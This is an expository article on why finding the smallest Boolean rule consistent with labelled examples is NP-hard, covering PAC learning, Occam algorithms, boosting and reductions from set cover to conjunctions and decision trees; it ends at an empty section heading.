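# Finding the smallest Boolean rule that fits the data: why it is NP-hard, and what learning theory accepts instead

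## Finding the smallest rule that fits a set of labelled examples

Computational learning theory studies what programs can learn from data, and how much time and data they need. One of its oldest problems is to find the smallest rule that reproduces every label in a set of examples. Each example has a list of yes/no properties and a yes/no label, such as a patient's symptoms and whether the patient has a particular disease. For many kinds of rule, nobody knows a fast algorithm for finding the smallest one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But a somewhat larger rule can still predict new cases well, and for some kinds of rule a fast algorithm finds one.

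### Rules and their sizes

A Boolean variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). With n variables, x1 to xn, an input is a string of n bits. For example, when n = 5, the input 10011 means that x1, x4 and x5 are 1 and x2 and x3 are 0. A rule, or hypothesis, is a function from such strings to 0 or 1, together with a fixed way of writing it down. The notation matters because the same function can be short in one notation and very long in another.

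A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x3 or NOT x3. A term, or conjunction, is an AND of literals, so it outputs 1 only when all its literals are true. An OR of terms is a formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF. For example, (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3 AND x5) is a DNF with two terms. Every Boolean function of n variables can be written as a DNF with one term for each input on which the function is 1, but that may take as many as 2^n terms. A decision tree tests a variable at its root, branches on the value, and continues testing variables until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output.

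The size of a conjunction is usually its number of literals, and that of a DNF its number of terms. For decision trees, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), a survey, counts leaves, while *Witty* (Staus, Komusiewicz and colleagues, 2024) counts inner nodes, where the tests sit. Both counts rank trees by size in the same order, because a tree with two branches at every test has exactly one more leaf than it has tests. Depth, the length of the longest path from root to leaf, is a different measure, and the tree with the fewest tests need not be the shallowest. Any rule can also be measured by the number of bits needed to write it down, which allows comparison across notations.

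### Seven examples on five variables

A sample is a list of m labelled examples, each an input with its label. A rule is consistent with the sample if it outputs the right label on every example in it. Here is a sample with m = 7 and n = 5:

| Input (x1 x2 x3 x4 x5) | Label |
|---|---|
| 11111 | 1 |
| 01011 | 0 |
| 01001 | 0 |
| 01111 | 0 |
| 10011 | 0 |
| 10010 | 0 |
| 10111 | 0 |

The conjunction x1 AND x2 fits the sample because both variables are 1 in the top row, and each of the other rows has a 0 in one of the first two places. The inputs 11111 and 01111 differ only in x1 but have different labels, so any conjunction that fits must contain x1. It must also contain x2, because 11111 and 10111 differ only in x2 and have different labels. So no shorter conjunction fits, and x1 AND x2 is the only one of size two that does.

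The smallest tree tests x1 and outputs 0 if x1 is 0; otherwise it tests x2 and outputs the value of x2. It has two tests and three leaves. Two tests are the minimum because a tree with one test computes a single literal or a constant, neither of which fits the sample. Testing x2 first gives the only other tree of this size that fits. As a DNF, x1 AND x2 has one term, but so does x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4 AND x5, which also fits the sample. The first has two literals and the second has five, so "smallest" is defined only once a measure of size has been chosen.

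The general task is the *minimum consistent hypothesis problem*, which is to find a consistent rule of the smallest size, s, given a sample and a class of rules. Complexity theory is usually stated in terms of yes/no questions, and the matching question is whether the class contains a consistent rule of size at most k. For conjunctions and the sample above, the answer is no at k = 1 and yes at k = 2. Trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the answer is yes gives s. Witty, a program by Staus and colleagues that computes minimum-size trees, works this way. It looks for a tree with one test, then two, and stops at the first success. Before moving to the next size, it has to rule out all trees of the current size.

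People want small rules for several reasons. A person can read and check a tree with three leaves. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) treats the number of leaves as critical to a tree's complexity because each leaf is equivalent to one if-then rule. Many practitioners also expect small trees to be more accurate on new data, but this is an empirical claim that needs evidence. Finally, a short rule saves storage when m is large enough, since anyone who has the inputs and the rule can rebuild all m labels. Naming one of the ten literals on five variables takes four bits, so x1 AND x2 takes eight bits, one more than the seven labels it replaces. The same rule would still take eight bits if it replaced seven thousand labels.

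### Why trying every rule fails

With five variables, a computer can test every conjunction. Each variable appears plain, appears negated or does not appear, so there are 3^n conjunctions, or 243 for n = 5. At n = 100 there are about 5 × 10^47, and a machine that checked a trillion per second would take about 10^28 years. Unrestricted Boolean functions are far more numerous. Each of the 2^n inputs can independently have output 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) functions, which is more than four billion for n = 5 and more than 10^308 for n = 10.

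Searching rules in order of increasing size helps when the smallest rule that fits has very few literals. On 100 variables, there are 19,800 conjunctions with exactly two literals but around 2 × 10^16 with ten. The number of conjunctions of k literals on n variables grows roughly like n^k, so checking them all is manageable for k = 2 but soon becomes impractical as k increases.

A search can be fast even when there are a huge number of candidates. Servedio describes an elimination algorithm from the 1980s that finds a consistent conjunction in a single pass through the examples whenever one exists. It starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, and for each example with label 1 it deletes the literals that are false there. In the sample above, it deletes the five negated literals when it reaches 11111, which leaves x1 AND x2 AND x3 AND x4 AND x5. This rule is consistent, but it has five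 literals where two would be enough. Showing that no similarly fast algorithm finds the smallest rule in general requires a theory of which problems are hard.

### P, NP and what "hard" means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes/no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the P versus NP problem (2022) defines NP by such a checking relation. Deciding whether a consistent conjunction of at most k literals exists is in NP because the conjunction itself is the proof, and an algorithm can check it by running it on the m examples and counting its literals. In the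 seven-example sample, two rows proved that one literal is too few, but nobody knows whether every "no" has a short proof of this kind.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would also give a fast one for A. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore prove P = NP. Whether P equals NP is an open question, but most researchers expect that it does not. The standard example of an NP-hard problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment makes an AND of clauses true, where each clause is an OR of three literals. The minimum consistent hypothesis problem is NP-hard for conjunctions, DNF formulas and decision trees.

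If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, but it does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. Lance Fortnow pointed out in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it gives nothing new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman, because reducing them to 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm is also far from polynomial, so it does not resolve whether P = NP.

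Because learners use random data, hardness results for learning often involve another class, RP. It contains the yes/no problems for which some polynomial-time algorithm that flips coins never outputs "yes" when the answer is no, and outputs "yes" at least half the time when the answer is yes. Repeating the algorithm makes the chance of missing a "yes" as small as desired. Most researchers think that RP is smaller than NP, and many hardness results for learning assume this, because a proof that ruled out only algorithms without randomness would not apply to most learning algorithms.

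### Learning as prediction

So far the rule has only had to fit the sample, but in most applications it has to work on cases that nobody has labelled yet. Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) gave a precise definition of this requirement.

In Valiant's setting there is an unknown target rule f from a known class, and an unknown probability distribution over the inputs on which f is 1. The learning algorithm can call the routine EXAMPLES, which returns a random input from that distribution, and the routine ORACLE, which returns the value of f at an input the algorithm picks (now called a membership query). The class is *learnable* if one algorithm succeeds for every target in the class and every distribution, in time polynomial in n, the size of the target and an adjustable number h. The algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, it produces a rule g from the same class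 that never outputs 1 where f outputs 0, and that wrongly outputs 0 on inputs of total probability at most 1/h.

Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise than the single h, and that allowing errors in both directions might suit other cases. Later work adopted both changes. In the modern version, as Servedio gives it, the distribution D covers all inputs, and the learner sees random inputs with their labels, both 1s and 0s. The error of a rule is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a fresh input from D. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1 and any distribution D, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error at most ε. This is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The learner needs the allowance ε because some inputs are so rare that no reasonable sample contains them, and it needs δ because a sample is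 occasionally very unrepresentative by chance.

Valiant required g to come from the same class as f, which is called *proper* learning. If the target is a DNF with three terms, for example, the answer must be one too. In *improper* learning, the answer can be any rule that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Some classes that are hard to learn properly are easy to learn improperly.

Brute force does well by this standard if one counts only the data. Servedio shows that a learner that always outputs a consistent rule from a finite class H needs at most (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) random examples. For conjunctions on 100 variables, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 1,129 examples, although the class has 5 × 10^47 members, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the class size. The bound does not limit the time needed to find a consistent rule, which is the difficulty for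 classes richer than conjunctions.

### Fitting, minimising and predicting

These tasks are easy to confuse, and people often cite a result about one to support a claim about another.

*Fitting* means finding any consistent rule, which is usually easy. A DNF formula can be built with one term for each example labelled 1, mentioning every variable. A lookup table also works and takes n + 1 bits per example, as Kearns and Vazirani note in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. More generally, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (ten Cate, 2026) proves that for formulas built from any fixed finite set of connectives, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a consistent formula exists and construct one if it does. The theorem does not cover classes whose definition limits size, such as DNF with at most three terms. Fitting a sample within that class already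 answers the yes/no question at k = 3.

Fitting also assumes that a consistent rule exists. If a few labels are wrong, the natural goal becomes a rule with as few mistakes as possible, which can be hard to find even where finding a consistent rule is easy. For conjunctions of unnegated variables, ten Cate shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a rule that does better than random guessing by a fixed margin, even on samples where some conjunction gets nearly every label right.

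*Minimising* asks for the smallest consistent rule. It concerns only the sample at hand, and probability plays no part in it.

Predicting means labelling inputs outside the sample, and consistency alone does not help with that. Of the four billion functions on five variables, 2^25, or about 34 million, are consistent with the seven examples, and exactly half of these output 1 on any given input outside the sample. Smallness is one possible basis for choosing among the consistent rules, but it offers no guarantee on a sample this small. The smallest consistent rule, x1 AND x2, and the five-literal conjunction agree on all seven examples but disagree on seven of the 32 possible inputs. If either is the true rule and all inputs are equally likely, choosing the other gives an error of 22 per cent. The label of any of those seven inputs, such as 11011, would eliminate one of the two rules.

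## How close to the smallest a rule must be to predict well

Seven examples could not separate x1 AND x2 from the five-literal conjunction that also fits them. More examples would, because a wrong rule that has fitted so far can fail on each new random example. *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, 1987) shows how many examples are enough to rule out all the bad rules. The number depends on the length of the rule that the learner outputs, and that rule may be much longer than the shortest one that fits. A learner can therefore predict well without exact minimisation, provided it has enough data.

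### Why a bad rule rarely survives

A rule is bad if its error is above ε. Suppose the learner draws m examples independently from the distribution D. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it labels all m correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With ε = 0.05, the probability that a bad rule labels 100 examples correctly is less than 0.6 per cent.

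This would be enough if the learner picked its rule before seeing the data, but it picks from the rules that fit the data. Among a thousand rules with errors just above 5 per cent, about six will fit 100 random examples by luck, and the learner may choose one of them. So the proof has to limit the probability that at least one bad rule fits all the examples. By the union bound, this probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that each bad rule fits. The bound doesn't require these events to be independent, which matters because two rules that disagree on few inputs tend to fit or fail together.

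What remains is to count the rules. Suppose each rule has a description in bits, and the learner outputs only rules with descriptions of at most b bits. There is one string of length 0, there are two of length 1, and so on up to 2^b of length b, which makes fewer than 2^(b+1) strings. Each string describes at most one rule, so the chance that some bad rule survives is less than 2^(b+1) × e^(−εm). This is at most δ when

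m ≥ ((b + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that *every* consistent rule of at most b bits has error at most ε, so the learner can output any one it finds. *Lecture 6* (Juba and Basich, 2015) gives the bound in this form, with the extra bit that comes from counting the shorter strings too. *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor* (Kanade, 2017) proves the version for a finite class H in the same way, with ln |H| in place of (b + 1) ln 2. This second version gave the 1,129 examples for conjunctions on 100 variables. Neither version assumes anything about D or about how the learner searches.

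### What extra length costs

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires 217 examples for an eight-bit rule such as x1 AND x2. The five-literal conjunction takes 20 bits at the same four bits per literal, so it needs 384. With m = 7 and b = 8, solving for ε gives 1.55. An error can never exceed 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing about an eight-bit rule even if the seven examples were random.

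Longer rules follow the same pattern. A learner needs 2,879 examples if it outputs rules of up to 200 bits, 5,652 for up to 400 bits, and 27,832 for up to 2,000 bits. If the shortest consistent rule has 200 bits and a fast algorithm finds one of 400, using the fast algorithm takes about twice as much data. Even a rule ten times too long takes only about ten times the data, which is often more practical than an exponential search. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only about 184 examples, whatever the value of b.

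If we ignore the small term for δ, the bound guarantees an error of at most b ln 2 / m. To guarantee an error of 5 per cent, the rule's description can be at most about a fourteenth as long as the list of labels. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion as the rule compresses the labels into a shorter description.

The proof as given fixes b before the sample arrives, but a learner seldom knows in advance how long its rule will be. If the rules are written in a code where no code word is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all code words is at most 1. Each rule of length ℓ can then have its own failure probability, δ × 2^(−ℓ), and these add up to at most δ. The condition m ≥ (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε now covers rules of all lengths at once. A learner that finds a 200-bit rule consistent with 5,000 random examples can conclude, with 99 per cent confidence, that the rule's error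 is at most 2.9 per cent.

These numbers of examples are sufficient, but fewer may be enough. A lower limit comes from the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of a class, the largest number d of inputs that rules in the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. In *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, Li, Tromp and Vitányi quote a theorem that a learner needs more than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples in the worst case. They also state that, for Boolean rules, d is at most log2 |H| and log2 |H| is at most nd. The worst-case need for data therefore grows with d, but the bit count log2 |H| can overstate d by a factor of up to n.

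### Occam algorithms

An algorithm may reasonably output longer rules for longer samples. The definition of an Occam algorithm sets a limit on how fast the length may grow. In the version that Kearns and Vazirani use, there are two constants, α ≥ 0 and β with 0 ≤ β < 1. Given any m examples labelled by a target from the class, the algorithm must output a consistent rule of at most

(ns)^α × m^β

bits, and it is efficient if its running time is polynomial in n, s and m. Here s is the length of the target's shortest description. The smallest rule that fits the sample is never longer than this, since the target itself fits. The 1987 definition, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) give it in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, leaves out n and allows s^c × m^β bits with c ≥ 1. An algorithm that always finds the exact minimum meets it with c = 1 and β = 0, the strictest values the definition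 permits.

To see how many examples such an algorithm needs, write K for (ns)^α and put the length into the bound. The condition becomes

εm ≥ (K m^β + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

The left side grows in proportion to m and the right side grows more slowly, so the condition holds once m is large enough. Li and colleagues leave out the extra bit and give an explicit solution, the larger of (2/ε) ln(1/δ) and ((2 ln 2) K/ε)^(1/(1−β)). Since β is a constant, both are polynomial in n, s, 1/ε and 1/δ, so every efficient Occam algorithm is a PAC learner.

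The exponent 1/(1 − β) matters a great deal. Solving the condition itself for K = 200, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 as before, gives these sample sizes:

| Longest rule allowed | Examples needed | Longest rule at that sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | 2,879 | 200 bits |
| 200 m^(1/4) bits | 39,100 | 2,800 bits |
| 200 log2 m bits | 42,800 | 3,100 bits |
| 200 √m bits | 7.7 million | 555,000 bits |
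| 200 m^(3/4) bits | 59 trillion | 4.3 trillion bits |

In every row the rule ends up about a fourteenth as long as the list of labels, because an error of 5 per cent requires that ratio. With a larger β, it takes more examples to reach it. The explicit formula gives a larger number of examples than the table, about 31 million at β = 1/2, because it simplifies the calculation by handling the two terms on the right separately, which adds a factor of four. The row for log2 m matters most in practice, since several fast algorithms produce rules longer than the minimum by a factor of about log m.

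At β = 1 the ratio never improves. A lookup table uses n + 1 bits per example, so the condition would require ε to be at least (n + 1) ln 2, which is more than 1 for every n. The table fits every sample but gives the same arbitrary answer on every input it does not contain. An algorithm that always compressed m labels to m/100 bits would do better, with a guaranteed error of about 0.7 per cent. But the bound would never guarantee less, however many examples the learner collected, and a PAC learner must achieve any ε the user asks for.

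*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) extends the argument to rules that contain real numbers, which have no finite description in bits. It replaces the length of the output with the VC dimension of the set of all rules that the algorithm might output for targets of size s and samples of size m. One example is learning a region of the plane made up of rectangles. Finding the fewest rectangles that cover the positive examples and avoid the negative ones is NP-hard, but an algorithm that uses somewhat more rectangles still learns the region.

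### Why the code must come before the data

A learner could see 1,000 labels and then invent a notation in which the single bit 1 stands for the lookup table of those labels. The bound with b = 1 and δ = 0.01 would wrongly give this rule an error of at most 0.6 per cent, although the table contains no information about other inputs. The first step of the proof fails here, because a bad rule survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m only if it was on the list before anyone drew the examples. A rule made to fit the sample survives with certainty. The learner therefore has to fix its notation before seeing the data, and the guarantee depends on the notation it chooses. A function that takes eight bits in one language may take thousands in another, which makes the guarantee weaker.

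Within that condition, the proof does not depend on short rules being simple. Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) shows this with a deliberately perverse class. From a numbered list of all possible rules, the class includes only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p no larger than the number of examples. The third rule in the class has the number 5^3125, which takes 7,257 bits to write down, and the later ones are far longer. But with 1,000 examples the class has only 168 rules. The chance that any of them has an error above 5 per cent and still fits all the data is below 10^(−20). Short descriptions help because there are few of them, and any other small list fixed in advance would work equally well in the proof.

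Philosophers have argued over what this means for Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Herrmann (2018) rejects the common view that the 1987 theorem justifies the maxim. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe his argument, his "Anti-Occam" algorithm searches only the most complex rules in a class. If it searches as many rules as an Occam algorithm does, the same proof gives it the same sample size. They add that his argument does not depend on this algorithm, because the proof works for any equally small set of rules chosen without regard to simplicity.

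Keinath-Esmail and Louis object that the comparison leaves out a requirement. The list must contain the target, or something close to it, because otherwise the learner may find no consistent rule. A bad rule on Shalizi's list of 168 almost never fits the data, but for most targets the list contains no good rule either. Searching short rules first avoids this problem. Length has a natural minimum, so a learner that knows nothing about the target can start there and raise the limit step by step until it finds a consistent rule. It can't start from the most complex rule instead, because in many notations any rule can be made longer. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore defend searching short rules first, but agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not show simple rules to be more likely true. They quote Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity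 with credibility".

I think that this reply is right as far as it goes, but it leaves a real assumption in place.

Few functions have a short description in any given notation. There are 2^1024 Boolean functions on ten variables, and fewer than 2^201 of them have descriptions of 200 bits or less. If the target has no such description, a learner limited to 200 bits will usually find no consistent rule, and the bound guarantees nothing.

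The list may depend on the target, which the learner does not know, because the target is also fixed before the sample. Li and colleagues use this to sharpen the count for conjunctions. The elimination algorithm never deletes a literal of the target. Suppose there are 10,000 variables and the target contains 9,900 literals. Once the algorithm has seen an example with label 1, its output can differ from the target only in the other 100 variables, which leaves 3^100 possible outputs instead of 3^10,000. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the number of examples that the bound requires falls from 219,815 to 2,290. The smaller number is enough even though the user cannot verify this without knowing how long the target is.

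### From learning back to short rules

The theorem shows that an algorithm that finds short consistent rules can learn. Blumer and colleagues' 1989 paper left open whether, conversely, every learnable class has an Occam algorithm. Board and Pitt's *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1992) proved this for classes *closed under exception lists*, which include many natural ones. In such a class, a polynomial-time algorithm can take any rule and any finite list of inputs, and produce another rule in the class that gives the opposite answer on exactly those inputs.

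We can change a decision tree's answer on any one input by adding at most n tests, where n is the number of variables. We follow the input to its leaf, test the remaining variables there until no other input follows the same path, and then change the answer for that path. Changing a conjunction's answer on one input can leave a rule that is no longer a conjunction. For example, on five variables, x1 AND x2 outputs 1 on eight inputs. Changing one of those outputs to 0 leaves seven, but a conjunction always outputs 1 on either zero inputs or a power of two.

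Given m examples, Board and Pitt's construction runs the PAC learner and answers each request for a random example with one drawn uniformly from the sample. It sets the learner's error to ε = m^(−1/(k+1)), where k is a constant that depends on the learner's running time. The learner's rule is then wrong on at most εm = m^(k/(k+1)) of the examples, and the algorithm that handles exceptions corrects those. The corrected rule is consistent with the sample, and it is short because the learner's rule can be no longer than its running time, which is polynomial in 1/ε. A smaller ε would leave fewer exceptions but allow a longer rule, and the chosen value makes both grow more slowly than m.

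For example, suppose the learner's rules have at most 1,000/ε bits, k = 1, and each exception takes 100 bits. With 100 million examples, ε is 1/10,000. The rule takes at most 10 million bits and the 10,000 exceptions take another million, so the total is at most 11 per cent of the length of the labels. With 10 billion examples, the total is at most 1.1 per cent.

Board and Pitt defined an Occam algorithm more loosely than the original definition did. Their algorithm receives s and δ as inputs, and its output may grow as δ shrinks, whereas the original takes only the sample. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, aims to show that the difference does not matter. The proof replaces both s and 1/δ with a single number y, made about as large as the sample allows, and then treats y as polynomially related to s. That is doubtful when the sample is much larger than the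 learner needs, because y grows with the sample size m while s stays fixed, and the limit on the output's length grows with y.

The algorithm can remove the dependence on δ more directly by running the learner with δ = 1/2 and repeating until the returned rule makes at most εm mistakes. It can count the mistakes because it has the whole sample. Reducing the chance of failure then takes more repetitions but does not make the rule longer. If s is unknown, the algorithm can try 1, 2, 4 and so on, with several repetitions at each value. With high probability it stops before its guess exceeds 2s.

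Exceptions matter only because an Occam algorithm's output must be consistent with the whole sample. If the definition allowed mistakes on a small fraction of the sample, the learner's own rule could be output unchanged. Keinath-Esmail proves that, under such a definition, every polynomial-time PAC learner is an approximate Occam algorithm, whether or not its class is closed under exception lists.

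### Majority votes and a single saved bit

Li and colleagues replace the list of exceptions with a majority vote among three rules, which they get by running the learner three times on a sample of, say, 10,000 examples. The first run has ε = 0.01, so its rule makes at most 100 mistakes. The second run gives each of those mistakes a weight of 0.005 and requires an error below 0.005, so the new rule must get all of them right. It makes fewer than 100 mistakes, all on other examples. The third run uses only the examples that one of the first two rules got wrong, and requires an error small enough that the third rule gets them all right. At most one of the three rules is therefore wrong on any example, so their majority vote is correct on the entire sample.

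A majority vote of several rules may not have the same form as the rules themselves. For example, a k-DNF is a DNF whose terms have at most k literals each. The majority of three k-DNF formulas can be written as a DNF, but its terms may have up to 2k literals. This is an obstacle for proper learning, which requires the output to belong to the class being learned. An improper learner can output the vote itself, so it doesn't need the class to be closed under majority vote.

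*Boosting*, which Schapire and Freund developed around 1990, runs a weak learner, whose rules need only be slightly better than guessing, many times on the same sample, each time giving more weight to examples that earlier rules got wrong. If every rule has a weighted error of at most 40 per cent, a weighted vote of about 50 ln m rules is consistent with all m examples. For a million examples that is 691 rules, each with a length that does not depend on m. So every class that is learnable in polynomial time has an improper Occam algorithm whose output length grows only with log m.

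Boosting also reduces the compression needed. Helmbold and Warmuth (1992), in *On Weak Learning*, studied algorithms that barely compress. Suppose that, for some m polynomial in n and s, an algorithm fits every sample of m examples with a rule from a class of at most 2^(m−1) rules, so that specifying the rule takes one bit fewer than recording the m labels. They showed that such an algorithm has a better than one in four chance of an error below 1/2 − (ln 2)/(4m). At m = 1,000 that is 49.98 per cent, which is useless by itself, but boosting can turn the algorithm into a learner with any error the user wants. Collecting more examples for the same algorithm would not do this, because its guaranteed error moves closer to one half as m grows.

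A rule may predict poorly if describing it takes as many bits as there are labels in the sample. Helmbold and Warmuth give an example with two equally likely inputs, where the target may be any of the four possible functions. The algorithm sees one example and outputs the constant function with that label, so it uses one bit to encode one label. If the target gives the two inputs different labels, the error is always exactly one half.

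The same result can be used to prove that short consistent rules are hard to find. If no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class, even improperly, then none can reliably encode the labels of samples from the class in even one bit fewer than there are labels. Helmbold and Warmuth apply this to finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, finite automata are not learnable in polynomial time, so every polynomial-time algorithm that fits samples labelled by them needs essentially as many bits as there are labels.

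## Why finding the exact minimum is NP-hard

A learner that always found the shortest consistent rule would need little data. Suppose the target is a conjunction of five literals on 10,000 variables, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 as before. If the learner may output any conjunction that fits, the Occam bound requires 219,815 examples. If it always outputs the shortest one, it uses at most five literals, because the target itself fits. At 15 bits per literal, that is at most 75 bits, and the bound drops to 1,146 examples. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, compared the two learners and showed that the second probably cannot run fast, because finding the shortest consistent conjunction is NP-hard.

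The proof is a reduction that rewrites each instance of a known NP-hard problem as a sample of labelled examples, so that a short consistent rule exists exactly when the original instance has a solution.

### Set cover and the shortest conjunction

In the set cover problem, the input is a collection of sets and a number k, and the question is whether some k of the sets together contain every element. A town choosing sites for fire stations faces this problem. The elements are streets, each site is the set of streets an engine can reach from it in time, and the town wants as few stations as possible.

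A set cover instance with n sets, S1 to Sn, becomes a sample over n variables, one per set. The all-ones input gets label 1. Each element u becomes an input with label 0 that has a 0 in position i if Si contains u and a 1 otherwise. Then k sets cover every element if and only if some conjunction of at most k literals fits the sample.

If k sets form a cover, the AND of their k variables fits the sample. It outputs 1 on the all-ones input. Each element u lies in one of these sets, so that set's variable is 0 on the input for u, and the AND outputs 0 there.

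Now suppose a conjunction of at most k literals fits. It outputs 1 on the all-ones input, so it contains no negated variable. It outputs 0 on the input for each element u, so at least one of its variables is 0 there, and the set matching that variable contains u. The sets matching its variables therefore cover every element, and there are at most k of them.

The seven examples on five variables are an instance of this construction. The six inputs with label 0 are named a, b, c, d, e and f, from the top of the table to the bottom. Since x1 is 0 on a, b and c, S1 = {a, b, c}. The other columns give S2 = {d, e, f}, S3 = {a, b, d, e}, S4 = {b} and S5 = {e}. Only S1 contains c and only S2 contains f, so every cover includes both. Together they cover all six inputs, so x1 AND x2 is the only consistent conjunction with two literals. S3 is the largest set, but any cover that includes it needs at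 least three sets.

Set cover is NP-hard because 3-SAT reduces to it. Take a formula with v variables and c clauses, and let the elements be those variables and clauses. Each of the 2v literals becomes a set containing its variable and every clause in which it occurs. Each variable lies in only two sets, one for the variable and one for its negation, so any cover contains at least v sets. A cover of exactly v sets picks one literal for each variable and so defines a truth assignment. Sets picked this way cover a clause exactly when the assignment makes one of the clause's literals true, so v sets are enough if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

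Together, the two reductions turn a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses into 501 examples on 200 variables. The formula is satisfiable if and only if a conjunction of at most 100 literals fits those examples. Without the length limit the problem would be easy, because the AND of all 200 variables fits the examples.

Haussler's theorem makes the two problems equivalent, so finding a shortest consistent conjunction can also be translated into set cover. Given any sample with at least one example labelled 1, the elimination algorithm keeps the literals that are true on all examples labelled 1. Each of these literals corresponds to the set of label-0 examples on which it is false. A shortest consistent conjunction then corresponds to a smallest cover of the label-0 examples, which is why the greedy method for set cover also finds fairly short conjunctions. Haussler's version also allows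 numerical attributes, so a literal may be a condition such as 5 < size < 12.

NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Real data, such as a table of patients and symptoms, may look nothing like a sample that encodes a difficult 3-SAT formula. Lance Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about. P versus NP was still open when he published it.

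### The same examples for decision trees

The set cover samples also make small decision trees hard to find. In any tree that fits such a sample, the all-ones input takes the 1-branch at every test and reaches a leaf that outputs 1. Every input with label 0 must leave this path before that leaf. It can leave at a test of xi only if its i-th bit is 0, which means that Si contains the element that the input represents. The sets whose variables are tested on the path therefore form a cover, so if the smallest cover has k sets, the path has at least k tests.

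One consistent tree has exactly k tests. It tests the k variables of a smallest cover in turn, outputs 0 as soon as one is 0, and outputs 1 if all are 1. So the smallest consistent tree has as many tests as the smallest cover has sets, and finding it is NP-hard. The argument counts the tests on a single path, so the shallowest consistent tree for these samples also has depth k, and minimising depth is NP-hard too. Sieling (2002), in *Minimization of Decision Trees is Hard to Approximate*, credits the reduction from shortest conjunctions to smallest consistent trees to Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp, who used it to prove that even a near-minimum tree is hard to find.

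The argument hardly depends on the form of the rule. If every variable that a rule reads is 1 on the input for u, the rule gives that input the same label as the all-ones input. So the variables that any consistent rule reads must correspond to a cover. Finding a consistent rule that reads as few variables as possible is therefore NP-hard for every class that includes ANDs of plain variables. One such class is the linear threshold functions, which add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the total is high enough. Van Horn (1994), in *Learning as Optimization*, proved that minimising their number of non-zero weights is NP-hard. Finding the smallest circuit of two-input gates that fits a sample is also NP-hard, because a circuit needs at least k − 1 such gates to read k variables, and k − 1 AND gates are enough to compute their conjunction.

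Hyafil and Rivest's *Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (1976) proved the hardness of minimising the average number of tests needed to identify an object, although papers on decision trees usually cite it for the hardness of finding small trees. Its input is a set of objects and a list of yes/no tests, and the tree has to identify every object. In the terms used here, each example has its own label. A tree that identifies n objects without useless tests always has n leaves and n − 1 tests, so all such trees have the same size.

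A teaching note called *Decision Tree* sets out Hyafil and Rivest's reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of deciding whether some of the triples in a given list together contain every element of a set exactly once. They add three extra objects to the elements. Each listed triple has a test for whether an object belongs to it, and each object has a test for that object alone. The number of tests applied to each object, summed over all objects, is lowest when each triple test splits off three objects that no earlier test has split off.

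The six elements and three extra objects make nine objects to identify. If two of the listed triples are disjoint, the tree can test for one and then the other, which leaves three groups of three. Within a group, identifying one object takes one more test and identifying each of the others takes two, or five in all. The first group then takes 3 × 1 + 5 = 8 tests and each of the other two takes 3 × 2 + 5 = 11, for a total of 30. If no two of the triples are disjoint, every tree needs at least 31 tests in total. So an algorithm that found the best tree would decide whether two of the triples are disjoint, and so form an exact cover.

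The usual citation therefore supports a related result, about average depth with many labels. The set cover argument is enough to show hardness for two labels when the goal is to minimize the number of tests. Irmai, Stein and Andres (2024), in the lecture notes *Machine Learning I*, also prove NP-hardness directly for trees that fit labelled binary data, again by reduction from exact cover by 3-sets.

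### Three colours and three terms

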